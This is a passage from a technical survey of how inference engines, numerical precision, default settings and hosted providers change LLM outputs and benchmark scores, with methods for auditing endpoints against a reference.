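The order of addition in attention can also depend on how the server divides the text. For example, a kernel might process keys in blocks of 32, and a prompt might have 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If nothing is cached, it processes all 128 tokens in four blocks. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different logits depending on whether an earlier request left part of it in the cache.

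To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a test of factual accuracy would not have detected this first difference. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

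### Greedy accuracy in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues (whose paper also appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) measured how much such differences change benchmark scores. They ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points.

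| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so chance alone could produce a figure close to the 9.15. If a model had an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Changing the hardware or batch size thus had about the same effect on this model's score as drawing new random answers. On the 500 MATH problems, its accuracy varied by only about one point, even though more than 90 per cent of its BF16 answers diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

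Answer length also varied. Across the BF16 configurations, the standard deviation of answer length for the same AIME problem averaged more than 9,000 tokens for the two R1 models, which are reasoning models, and about 210 tokens or less for the other two models.

The paper also gives the probabilities at one point where two BF16 answers diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, the two words were almost exactly tied at 46.6 per cent, and the model chose "have". The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step was probably enough to erase the lead of "know".

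Token probabilities generally varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. The researchers suggest that using more GPUs makes the order of addition vary more, and that small batches need more sequential steps, in which rounding errors accumulate.

### The same test with sampling

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.7 in six configurations, combining two or four GPUs with the same three batch sizes. They averaged accuracy over several runs in each configuration, then calculated the standard deviation of the six averages. The table gives the results for AIME in percentage points.

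| Model | BF16, 16 runs | BF16, 64 runs | FP32, 16 runs | FP32, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 1.72 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

The spread is much smaller than under greedy decoding, and in BF16 it shrinks for every model with more runs. On MATH-500, with four runs per configuration, the BF16 spread was 0.3 to 0.6 points.

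FP32 usually gave the smaller spread. The researchers note that with 64 runs, however, the R1-distilled Qwen model varied twice as much in FP32 as in BF16, which they attribute to the small number of problems. Llama 3.1 also varied more in FP32 with 16 runs. A standard deviation calculated from six values is itself uncertain by about a third, so neither case is good evidence that FP32 makes results less stable.

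The configurations seem to have shared their random numbers, because Qwen2.5 scored exactly the same in all six under FP32. In BF16, rounding differences make some answers diverge, and each of these is effectively a new sample from that point on. More runs average out this noise, as they do ordinary sampling noise. Sampling alone would give a standard error of up to 2.3 points for 16 runs of 30 problems (480 answers), and up to 1.1 points for 64 runs. Every value in the table is below these limits, so the experiment gives no evidence that any configuration made a model better or worse on average, although many individual answers must have changed.

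### Five engines against a reference

A different engine changes more than the order of addition. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on science, school mathematics, factual questions and programming. All runs used 16-bit weights, an H100 GPU, greedy decoding and one request at a time. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that every engine would receive the same text.

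The engines were vLLM 0.10.2, SGLang 0.5.2, LMDeploy 0.10.1, Ollama 0.13.5 and llama.cpp (used through version 0.3.16 of its Python package). The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy.

| Model and test | Transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, school mathematics | 78.47 | 78.24 | 73.54 | 61.87 | 78.24 | 78.32 |
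| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 84.23 | 84.15 | 84.53 | 74.30 | 84.23 | 83.85 |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 90.83 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.75 | 90.45 | 90.47 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, science | 33.33 | 31.82 | 35.86 | 27.27 | 31.31 | 33.84 |
| Qwen3 30B, science | 45.45 | 42.42 | 40.40 | 45.45 | 41.41 | 40.15 |

The largest gap is 16.6 points, between Transformers and Ollama in the first row. On that test, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference on 27.4 per cent of the questions, or about 360 of 1,319, so more answers changed than the gap in scores shows. On the science questions, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter under Ollama.

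The five models ranked in the same order as under Transformers in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and test. The exception involved two models that were already close. Transformers had the best average rank of the engines, but its lead was not statistically significant, and it was the sole winner in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and test.

The researchers ran every configuration with twelve seeds. Except on the factual questions, most engines produced the same score all twelve times, as expected from greedy decoding with one request at a time. vLLM's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points on the science questions for the largest reasoning model. Repeats with identical answers add no information, so the science scores are still based on 198 questions.

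Similar gaps appeared in other conditions. On an L40 GPU, the largest spread in school mathematics was 17.2 points. With four requests per batch, the R1-distilled Qwen model's score still varied by 4.6 points between the four implementations that support batching. At a temperature of 0.7, Ollama scored 61.7 per cent with this model, compared with 61.9 per cent under greedy decoding, and the spread between engines barely changed.

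Pape and colleagues also measured safety with jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench. The attack success rate of the R1-distilled Qwen model differed by 8.9 percentage points between the highest and lowest of six implementations, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all the attacks under every one. The standard benchmark has 100 harmful requests, so 8.9 points is about nine requests. They traced the causes of score differences only for mathematics and science, so it is unclear whether rounding or a changed setting made the jailbreak rate vary between servers.

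### Defaults behind the largest gaps

Some engines silently changed the prompt or the decoding rule. Ollama added a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks where a text starts, even with the option meant to leave the prompt unchanged turned on. LMDeploy did the same for the R1-distilled Qwen model. The researchers' chat template already contained this token, so the model received it twice. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use one.

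Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. The usual form of this penalty divides a positive logit by 1.1 if the token has already appeared. A logit of 20 falls to 18.2, so greedy decoding passes over that token if any new token has a logit above 18.2. Mathematics requires a model to repeat digits and symbols constantly, which may be why the penalty did so much damage there.

Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults one at a time. The table shows the effect on the R1-distilled Qwen model's score in school mathematics.

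| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.47% |
| Ollama, default settings | 61.87% |
| Ollama without the added start token | 69.22% |
| Ollama without the repetition penalty | 73.54% |
| LMDeploy, default settings | 73.54% |
| LMDeploy without the added start token | 78.24% |

The two corrections to Ollama add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap of 16.6, so the defaults probably account for all or nearly all of the gap. The exact share is uncertain because the two effects may overlap, and the study reports no run with both corrections.

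With Ollama left out and LMDeploy's start token removed, the remaining engines score between 78.24 and 78.47 per cent on this test, a difference of three questions in 1,319. The gap with Ollama persists at a temperature of 0.7, but the same defaults include a repetition penalty, which acts at every temperature. The gap is therefore weak evidence that rounding differences alone would have changed the sampled score.

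The defaults explain less of the variation on the science questions. Even without Ollama, the R1-distilled Qwen model scored between 31.31 and 35.86 per cent, a gap of nine questions out of 198, and removing LMDeploy's start token didn't change the model's score. If 30 answers changed between right and wrong from one engine to another, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so a gap this large between the best and worst of five implementations could easily be chance.

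### Numerical drift

After correcting for the defaults, Pape and colleagues looked for engine features that change the arithmetic and turned them off one by one.

Prefix caching changes how an engine divides up a prompt, as in the example with 80 cached tokens. Turning it off raised the R1-distilled Qwen model's science score by 3.5 points under Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points under llama.cpp. CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine can replay quickly. Disabling them often left the score unchanged and otherwise moved it by at most 1.5 points.

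The engines also differ in how they break ties. When two tokens tie for the largest logit, PyTorch always picks the one with the lower token ID. LMDeploy searches for the largest logit with many parallel threads, so which token it picks depends on their timing. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the R1-distilled Qwen model's science score by 3.5 points, but most other scores changed little or not at all.

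The study contains 42 tests of these three features, across three models and two benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 17, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 9, as one would expect if the features change some answers without making the model systematically better or worse. Even where accuracy stayed the same, some answers changed.

The researchers also compared the engines' intermediate results layer by layer. They found no single layer that caused the differences. Small errors accumulated through the model until, at some position in the output, a different candidate token ranked first.

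### Other defaults that change a score

Masoudian and colleagues examined what happens when a researcher specifies no generation settings. The table lists the values that three frameworks then used for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Top-k is the number of most likely tokens the sampler may choose from.

| Setting | Hugging Face | vLLM 0.8.5 | Ollama 0.31.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
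| Top-p | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Top-k | 20 | off | 40 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 20 | 16 | unlimited |

Hugging Face takes most of these values from a file that the model's developers supply, but this use of vLLM ignored the file. The 16-token limit would cut off almost any explanation, so a model tested this way could fail just because it ran out of tokens.

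The researchers tested three small models on six benchmarks in five frameworks, and averaged the variance between frameworks across all models and benchmarks. With greedy decoding and a common length limit, the average variance was 39 per cent of its value under default settings. The other 61 per cent came from sampling noise and differing defaults, which a researcher can reduce by setting the parameters explicitly.

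The 39 per cent includes effects other than rounding error, such as LangChain's changes to prompts. Masoudian and colleagues also found that vLLM's greedy scores matched Hugging Face's almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but differed significantly for Qwen on 10 of 11 measures. They attribute the Qwen difference to vLLM's kernels, but their description of the greedy settings doesn't mention the repetition penalty. If they left it at its default, Hugging Face penalised repeated tokens for Qwen and vLLM did not, while both used 1.0 (no penalty) for Llama and Gemma. The penalty could then explain some of the difference.

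Defaults can matter even more for AI agents, which act by calling tools. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same request, including a list of available tools, to four servers with their default settings.

| Server | Response to the request |
|---|---|
| Ollama 0.30.8 | Rejects it for Phi-3 and Gemma 3, accepts it for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.2 |
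| llama.cpp | Runs the Phi-3 and Gemma 3 files that Ollama rejects |
| vLLM | Rejects it for both models tested unless the operator sets two start-up options |
| SGLang | Accepts it but returns the model's tool call as ordinary text |

Ollama rejects the request before the model runs. The evaluation program in this study retried the request, then stored a generic error message as the model's response. A simple count would give Phi-3 and Gemma 3 a valid tool call rate of 0 per cent. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, every response from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 contained a valid call. An evaluation of harmful tool use with the same fault would record no harmful calls, even from a model that would make them.

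No single format suited every model. Describing the tools only in the prompt raised the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 59 to 91 per cent, but lowered Llama 3.2's from 60 to 44 per cent, because Llama has its own format for tool calls. These rates are imprecise, as they come from eight attempts per model. The rejections are more certain, since they occurred on every attempt and recurred on two other tasks. Tang and Zheng caution that a later release of Ollama could accept or reject different models.

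### Changes between releases of one engine

Few controlled studies compare successive releases of the same inference server. The comparisons above are between engines or between configurations of one engine, and most of the evidence on releases comes from developers' documentation and reports of problems. The fix to vLLM's FP8 attention on Hopper GPUs is a rare case with accuracy scores from before and after the change.

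The best-documented upgrade is vLLM's move from its original core, V0, to a rewritten one, V1. One change listed in vLLM's *v1 guide* is that V1 processes long prompts in chunks whenever it can, while V0 did so only for some models. Chunking can change the order in which numbers are added.

V1 also changed which log-probabilities the server returns. By default, they are now computed from the model's raw output, before the sampler applies the temperature or any penalties. vLLM documented this difference in its guide for release 0.8.4. For the toy vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives the first token a probability of 0.87 (log-probability −0.14), while its raw probability is 0.67 (log-probability −0.41). A researcher who compared log-probabilities from before and after the change could therefore measure a large difference even if both versions sampled in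 the same way.

This change affected ServiceNow, which uses vLLM in reinforcement learning. In such training, the inference engine writes answers and reports their log-probabilities, and a separate program uses them to update the model. Any mismatch between the two programs can distort the training. According to ServiceNow's *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026), the new engine matched the old one only after four corrections:

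- returning log-probabilities after the sampler's adjustments
- setting options whose defaults differed in V1
- fixing how the engine loads updated weights while it is running
- computing the final layer, which produces the logits, in FP32

tokenfeed's *fix the engine before you change the objective*, a summary of the work, gives the releases as 0.8.5 and 0.18.1. Many other things changed between them, so the case doesn't show what a single upgrade would do. It does show that an upgrade can change defaults, reported values and arithmetic all at once.

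In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a post on vLLM's forum, developers of the training library prime-rl reported worse rewards after upgrading to that release. They suspected changes to the sampler. Returning the log-probabilities from an earlier point in the sampling process made no difference to the rewards. The post doesn't establish whether the new release or another part of their upgrade caused the problem.

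Developers run tests that could catch such changes. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, part of the manual for its reinforcement-learning library, tells them to compare the probabilities that different programs assign to the same tokens. A score of 1.0 means a perfect match, and anything above 1.05 needs investigation. The manual's example scores lie between 1.01 and 1.04. Two programs can therefore pass the test and still differ by a few per cent in the average token's probability, which is enough to make many long answers diverge.

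Even studies that name the same engine may have run different code. Masoudian and colleagues used the V0 core of vLLM 0.8.5, while Pape and colleagues used release 0.10.2. Some defaults stay the same across releases. Ollama's default repetition penalty was 1.1 in both release 0.13.5, which Pape and colleagues tested, and release 0.31.1.

### Deterministic modes and their cost

An operator can remove the effect of other users' traffic by using batch-invariant kernels, which add their terms in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines built a version of vLLM that uses such kernels for matrix multiplication, attention, and RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers between layers.

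Attention was the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. With 1,000 tokens in the cache, an ordinary kernel might divide the work into four parts of 250 tokens, or into a different number of parts when the server is busier. The batch-invariant method fixes the part size at 256 tokens, so it always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232.

The fixed order makes the server slower, because the kernels can no longer adapt to the batch. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, 62 per cent longer than standard vLLM. vLLM now has its own batch-invariant mode, and SGLang has a similar deterministic mode. Morph (2026), a company that sells models for editing code, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent. The slowdown will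 depend on the model, the hardware and the length of the answers.

Computing in FP32 lets the order of addition vary but makes each rounding error so small that the chosen token rarely changes. It therefore also helps when the type or number of GPUs changes, as the twelve-configuration experiment showed. According to Yuan and colleagues, it needs twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. This uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged between configurations. However, a model evaluated in FP32 may give different answers from the BF16 version that people use.

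Neither method corrects an extra start token or a repetition penalty. A deterministic mode also doesn't make two builds agree. In the example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, one deterministic build could always add the small numbers first and return 1.0078, while another always added 1.0 earlier and returned 1. With Qwen3 4B on the science questions, llama.cpp and SGLang were each run repeatedly, and each server's score was the same in all twelve runs, but the two scores were four points apart. Determinism turns the random noise within each build into a fixed difference between builds, which more samples per prompt cannot average out.

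Two programs can produce exactly the same results, but their developers have to match every calculation. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the vLLM and TorchTitan teams did this for reinforcement learning with Qwen3 1.7B. They started from vLLM's batch-invariant mode and checked every kernel used in training and inference until the two programs' results were identical bit for bit. An upgrade to either program could introduce a new kernel, which the developers would also have to check.

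## Observations of hosted models

Many evaluators send prompts to a hosted service instead of running the model themselves. The service's operator chooses the engine, build, number formats and GPU, and can change any of them without notice. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' servers through one interface, spreads requests across providers by default, so two identical requests can reach different companies.

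An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's listings declare BF16, FP8, FP4 or 4-bit integers for some endpoints and no precision for others, and that the price of one model can vary thirtyfold. A higher price doesn't guarantee higher precision. The LessWrong post *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your …* found that the most expensive and cheapest endpoints for Llama 3.3 70B, a BF16 model, both declared FP8, while one priced between them declared BF16.

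### Identical requests with different answers

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) asked eight open models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times at temperature zero, to 33 providers through OpenRouter and to five model configurations on their own hardware, and collected about a million labels. Through the router, 26 to 92 per cent of sentences received the same label every time, depending on the model, whereas all of them did on the researchers' own hardware.

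For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within single providers, so using only one provider would have left most of it in place.

Requiring 100 identical labels is strict, because a sentence with a 1 per cent chance of an unusual label on each attempt has only a 37 per cent chance of passing. The result shows that individual labels change, but the overall share of sentences in each category may have hardly changed.

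The outputs of closed models also vary. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested seven models through two routes each. At temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its full output on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on 2 of 70 through Amazon Bedrock. Its final label changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on none through Bedrock, a difference that could be due to chance. The study detected no difference between routes in the labels of the other six models.

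In one comparison, the route does seem to have changed the model's error rate. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a judge that could either pick a side or call the evidence conflicting. With the same prompts and greedy decoding, two routes gave the same verdict in 217 of 279 cases. In the 147 cases where the evidence did conflict, the model wrongly picked a side 48.3 per cent of the time on one route and 38.8 per cent on the other.

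The confidence intervals of those two rates overlap, but the model judged the same cases on both routes, so a paired comparison is more informative. The verdict changed from picking a side to "conflicting" in 28 cases and the other way in 5. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 15,000 tries. The study did not identify the cause, and it covers only one model on two routes.

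### Benchmark scores and their causes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each model on each provider. Every model's score varied by provider. Four runs of 198 questions give 792 answers, so the difference between two providers' scores has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, and small differences could be due to chance.

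Epoch AI also looked for the causes of the gaps. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Several cut answers off below their advertised limit. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three reasoning effort levels because the setting was not passed correctly from OpenRouter.

In this experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. If a provider failed to answer a tenth of the questions, a model with a true accuracy of 75 per cent would score 67.5 per cent. On its public benchmark pages, Epoch AI usually resolves such errors before it reports a score instead of counting them as wrong answers.

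Providers served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI attributes this to bugs that providers fix in the months after a release. An endpoint can therefore score higher later even if its weights and precision stay the same.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, requested up to 32,000 tokens per answer and checked every provider's limit beforehand. Twelve models had at least one provider with a lower limit, and the study excluded those providers. Without this check, the router could have sent some questions to providers that cut the answers short.

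### Scores relative to a reference server

A provider's score is easier to interpret next to a score from a server whose configuration is known. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs each model on its own machines and reports the endpoint's accuracy as a percentage of that reference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the index gives equal weight to three tests:

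- 500 tool-calling tasks, run 3 times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run 10 times
- 25 questions about documents of roughly 100,000 tokens, run 25 times

Some references use lower precision than BF16. The GLM-5.3-Flash reference uses FP8 weights and an FP8 cache. The gpt-oss-120b reference uses MXFP4 expert weights and a BF16 cache, because OpenAI trained the released model with its expert weights in MXFP4. A gpt-oss-120b endpoint listed as four-bit may therefore be serving the original weights, whereas a four-bit Llama 3.3 70B has lost precision.

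Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists fifteen providers of gpt-oss-120b, with scores at high reasoning effort from 78 to 104 per cent of the reference. Ten of them score between 97 and 104 per cent. The lowest are Google Vertex at 78, Together AI at 81 and Groq at 90.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index, it named causes for some low scores. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22 per cent on tool calling, against 37 per cent for the reference. The company attributes such gaps to how providers parse and format the calls. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored at most half as much as the reference on Humanity's Last Exam. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference within the margin of error.

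Faults of this size are enough to produce the lowest scores in the index without any change in precision. The table shows their effect on a hypothetical endpoint that otherwise matches its reference exactly.

| Fault | Tool calling | Hard reasoning | Long documents | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool-call parser | 59 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Output limit | 100 | 50 | 100 | 83 |
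| Both | 59 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

On GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring endpoints returned about half as many output tokens as the reference. This suggests output limits or reduced reasoning effort rather than quantisation, because Lotfi and colleagues found that quantised reasoning models usually produce more tokens.

The index's confidence intervals reflect variation between repeats of the same questions, so they don't show how an endpoint would do on other tasks. Even if all fifteen providers' endpoints were perfectly faithful, there would be about an even chance that at least one fell outside its 95 per cent interval. Because all three tests measure capability, an endpoint that scores 100 per cent could still refuse more or fewer requests than the reference.

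### Faults in running services

Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a fault caused by the server's version. Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with 32 runs per host and reasoning effort set to high. One host ran an older build of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. The weights were correct, and the requests raised no error.

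Bugs can also affect models served by their own developers. Anthropic disclosed that bugs affected Claude between August and early September 2025. The LessWrong post on provider pinning warns that research on Claude from those weeks may reflect those bugs. A researcher who had pinned both the provider and the model name would still have collected the affected answers.

Readers of the post added two smaller cases. One found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes put stray words, including a Bulgarian one, before a numerical answer when requests reached Anthropic through OpenRouter, but not when they went to Anthropic directly. Another found a prompt that Claude always answered correctly on Amazon Bedrock but only about 70 per cent of the time on Anthropic's own interface. Both cases rest on very few prompts, and neither has a confirmed cause.

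### Two FP8 providers and illegible reasoning

A provider's configuration can also create a false finding about a model's behaviour. In a 2025 paper, Arun Jose reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 sometimes write chains of thought that people cannot read. All his R1 requests went to one provider, Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the experiment with the same code on another provider, Novita. Each run collected three answers to each of 100 science questions, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was.

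| Measure | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. With about 300 responses per provider, the difference in mean illegibility is far too large to be due to chance. Both providers seem to have used FP8 weights, so the declared precision doesn't explain the difference.

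DeepSeek had stopped offering R1 by the time of the second run, so there was no official server to check either provider against. Novita's better accuracy is the main reason to think that Targon's server was the faulty one. Jose accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated his results and wrote that he should have run capability tests on each provider instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

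### Moonshot's checks of Kimi providers

Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, publishes tests that anyone can run on a provider that serves these models. The earlier version of the tests focused on tool calls, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* extended them to a reasoning model. Users compare a provider's tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service using an F1 score, which falls when the provider makes extra calls or misses some.

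The prompt format alone can cause a low score on this test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the test on vLLM, traces problems to the chat template, and recommends using model files whose templates date from after a particular update. Two providers with identical weights, precision and engine could therefore get different scores because one downloaded the model before that update.

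Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives reference scores from the company's own service, including 98.4 per cent on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs. The settings are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and up to 98,304 tokens per answer. A provider with a lower token limit might miss the reference score even with perfect arithmetic.

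EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes another check, which runs before any benchmark and tests whether a Kimi K2 deployment accepts only the official values of temperature, top-p and the repetition-related penalties. The check sends requests with other values, which the server should reject. It can't detect rounded weights or a compressed cache.

### Comparing samples with a reference

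A low benchmark score is an indirect sign that an endpoint differs from its reference. A two-sample test asks more directly whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Parikh describes *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which used such a test on 31 Llama endpoints and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

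MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

x and x′ are answers from the endpoint, y and y′ are answers from the reference, and k measures the similarity of two texts. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. In the simplest case, k is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, and the formula becomes the sum of the squared differences between the two versions' probabilities. For the three-token example used earlier, that is 0.02² + 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.0014. Long answers are almost never identical, so comparing them requires a k that also reflects partial similarity.

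Parikh's own audit uses one-word answers, which are easier to count. It covers 96 OpenRouter endpoints of 13 open models and includes a test that works as follows:

1. Ask the endpoint 96 questions, such as "Name a smell", four times each at temperature 1.
2. Collect answers from the same model's other providers on the same day and pool them.
3. For each question, calculate the distance between the endpoint's answer frequencies and the pool's, then average over the questions.
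4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the endpoint and the pool 1,000 times, and recalculate the average distance each time.
5. Count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, which Parikh then corrects for testing many endpoints.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

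Unlike the ordinary KL divergence, this distance stays finite when one side gives an answer that the other never gives. With only four answers per question, it would be well above zero even for a perfect copy, so the shuffles are needed to show how large it gets by chance.

The test needs 384 queries per endpoint. The whole audit, including endpoints that Parikh could not score, took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. It flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints as different from their peers.

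### Power against quantisation

Parikh's audit did not include deliberately quantised copies, but a rough calculation shows how well such a test could detect them. Suppose each of the 96 questions has two equally likely answers, the reference probabilities are known exactly, and quantisation shifts some probability from one answer to the other. The table uses a chi-squared test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which behaves much like the Jensen–Shannon distance for small differences.

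| Shift in each answer's probability | Chance of detection with 384 queries | Queries needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 25% | about 1,000 |
| 5 points | about 8% | about 4,000 |
| 1 point | about 5% | about 100,000 |

In the experiments described earlier, the average total variation per token was 0.04 to 0.05 for published 4-bit Llama models and at most about 0.04 for an FP8 cache. At shifts of this size, a test with 384 queries would miss more than nine quantised endpoints in ten. The actual detection rate could be higher, because contested answers shift more than the average token, or lower, because correcting for testing many endpoints makes the test stricter.

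The 22 flagged endpoints are therefore more likely to differ in some larger way than in rounding. The reasoning setting was one such difference. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did, and one did on 38 per cent of calls.

Text that a provider adds to the prompt is another possible cause of different outputs. Of 95 endpoints whose model was also available from other providers, 19 charged for more input tokens than the others did for the same message, which suggests an extra instruction or a different chat template. Parikh cites *AgentProv*, in which an added system prompt made the test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly reject genuine models 67 per cent of the time.

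### Identifying the model behind an endpoint

Parikh also asked which of 94 known models each endpoint most resembled. For every model m, the method adds up a score over the endpoint's answers:

score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)]

Here n is the number of times model m gave that answer in earlier sampling, N is the number of answers on record for that question, and V is the number of distinct answers from all models plus one. For example, suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight samples and another in none, and V is 20. If the endpoint answers "petrichor", the first model gets log(6.1 / 10) and the second gets log(0.1 / 10), a likelihood ratio of 61 to 1 in favour of the first.

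Parikh's tests identified the right model 92.5 per cent of the time from forty answers. In the audit, 92 of the 96 endpoints matched their advertised model.

| Claimed model | Declared precision | Closest match | Result of further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | FP8 | Gemma 4 31B | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not stated | Kimi K2 | Probably K2.5 with reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Not stated | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved |
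| DeepSeek V4 Flash | FP4 | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved |

The 92 matches do not show that those endpoints ran at full precision. A quantised model usually still resembles its original more than it resembles any other model, so this method can detect a substituted model but will rarely detect quantisation.

The unresolved Mistral endpoint belongs to the model's developer. It may serve a newer release under the older name, or the right weights with a fixed 12-token prefix added. Evaluators therefore can't be sure what is running even when they buy access directly from a model's developer.

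### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return token log-probabilities, which allow a much more sensitive test. An auditor picks a prompt with more than one plausible one-word answer, requests a single token, and records the probability of one candidate. Repeating the request several times gives a mean and a standard deviation. The auditor then repeats the procedure daily and investigates any shift in the mean that is much larger than the usual variation.

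Suppose a new build raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.53. An auditor who can only count sampled answers needs about 2,200 of them for an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change, even if the old probability is known exactly. If the service reports the probability itself, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between requests, ten requests before the change and ten after are enough, because the difference would be almost seven times its standard error.

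Fu and colleagues found that contested tokens also vary most between ordinary runs, so the best prompts for this purpose are the noisiest. An auditor should use several prompts and take the baseline at several times of day to cover different server loads.

Many endpoints don't support log-probability tracking. *Cherry-pick Override* used a second route only because the first did not return log-probabilities, and so discovered that the two disagreed. A server upgrade can also change which log-probabilities are returned, as vLLM's move to V1 did, and a tracker would wrongly report that as a change in the model.

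### From a difference to its cause

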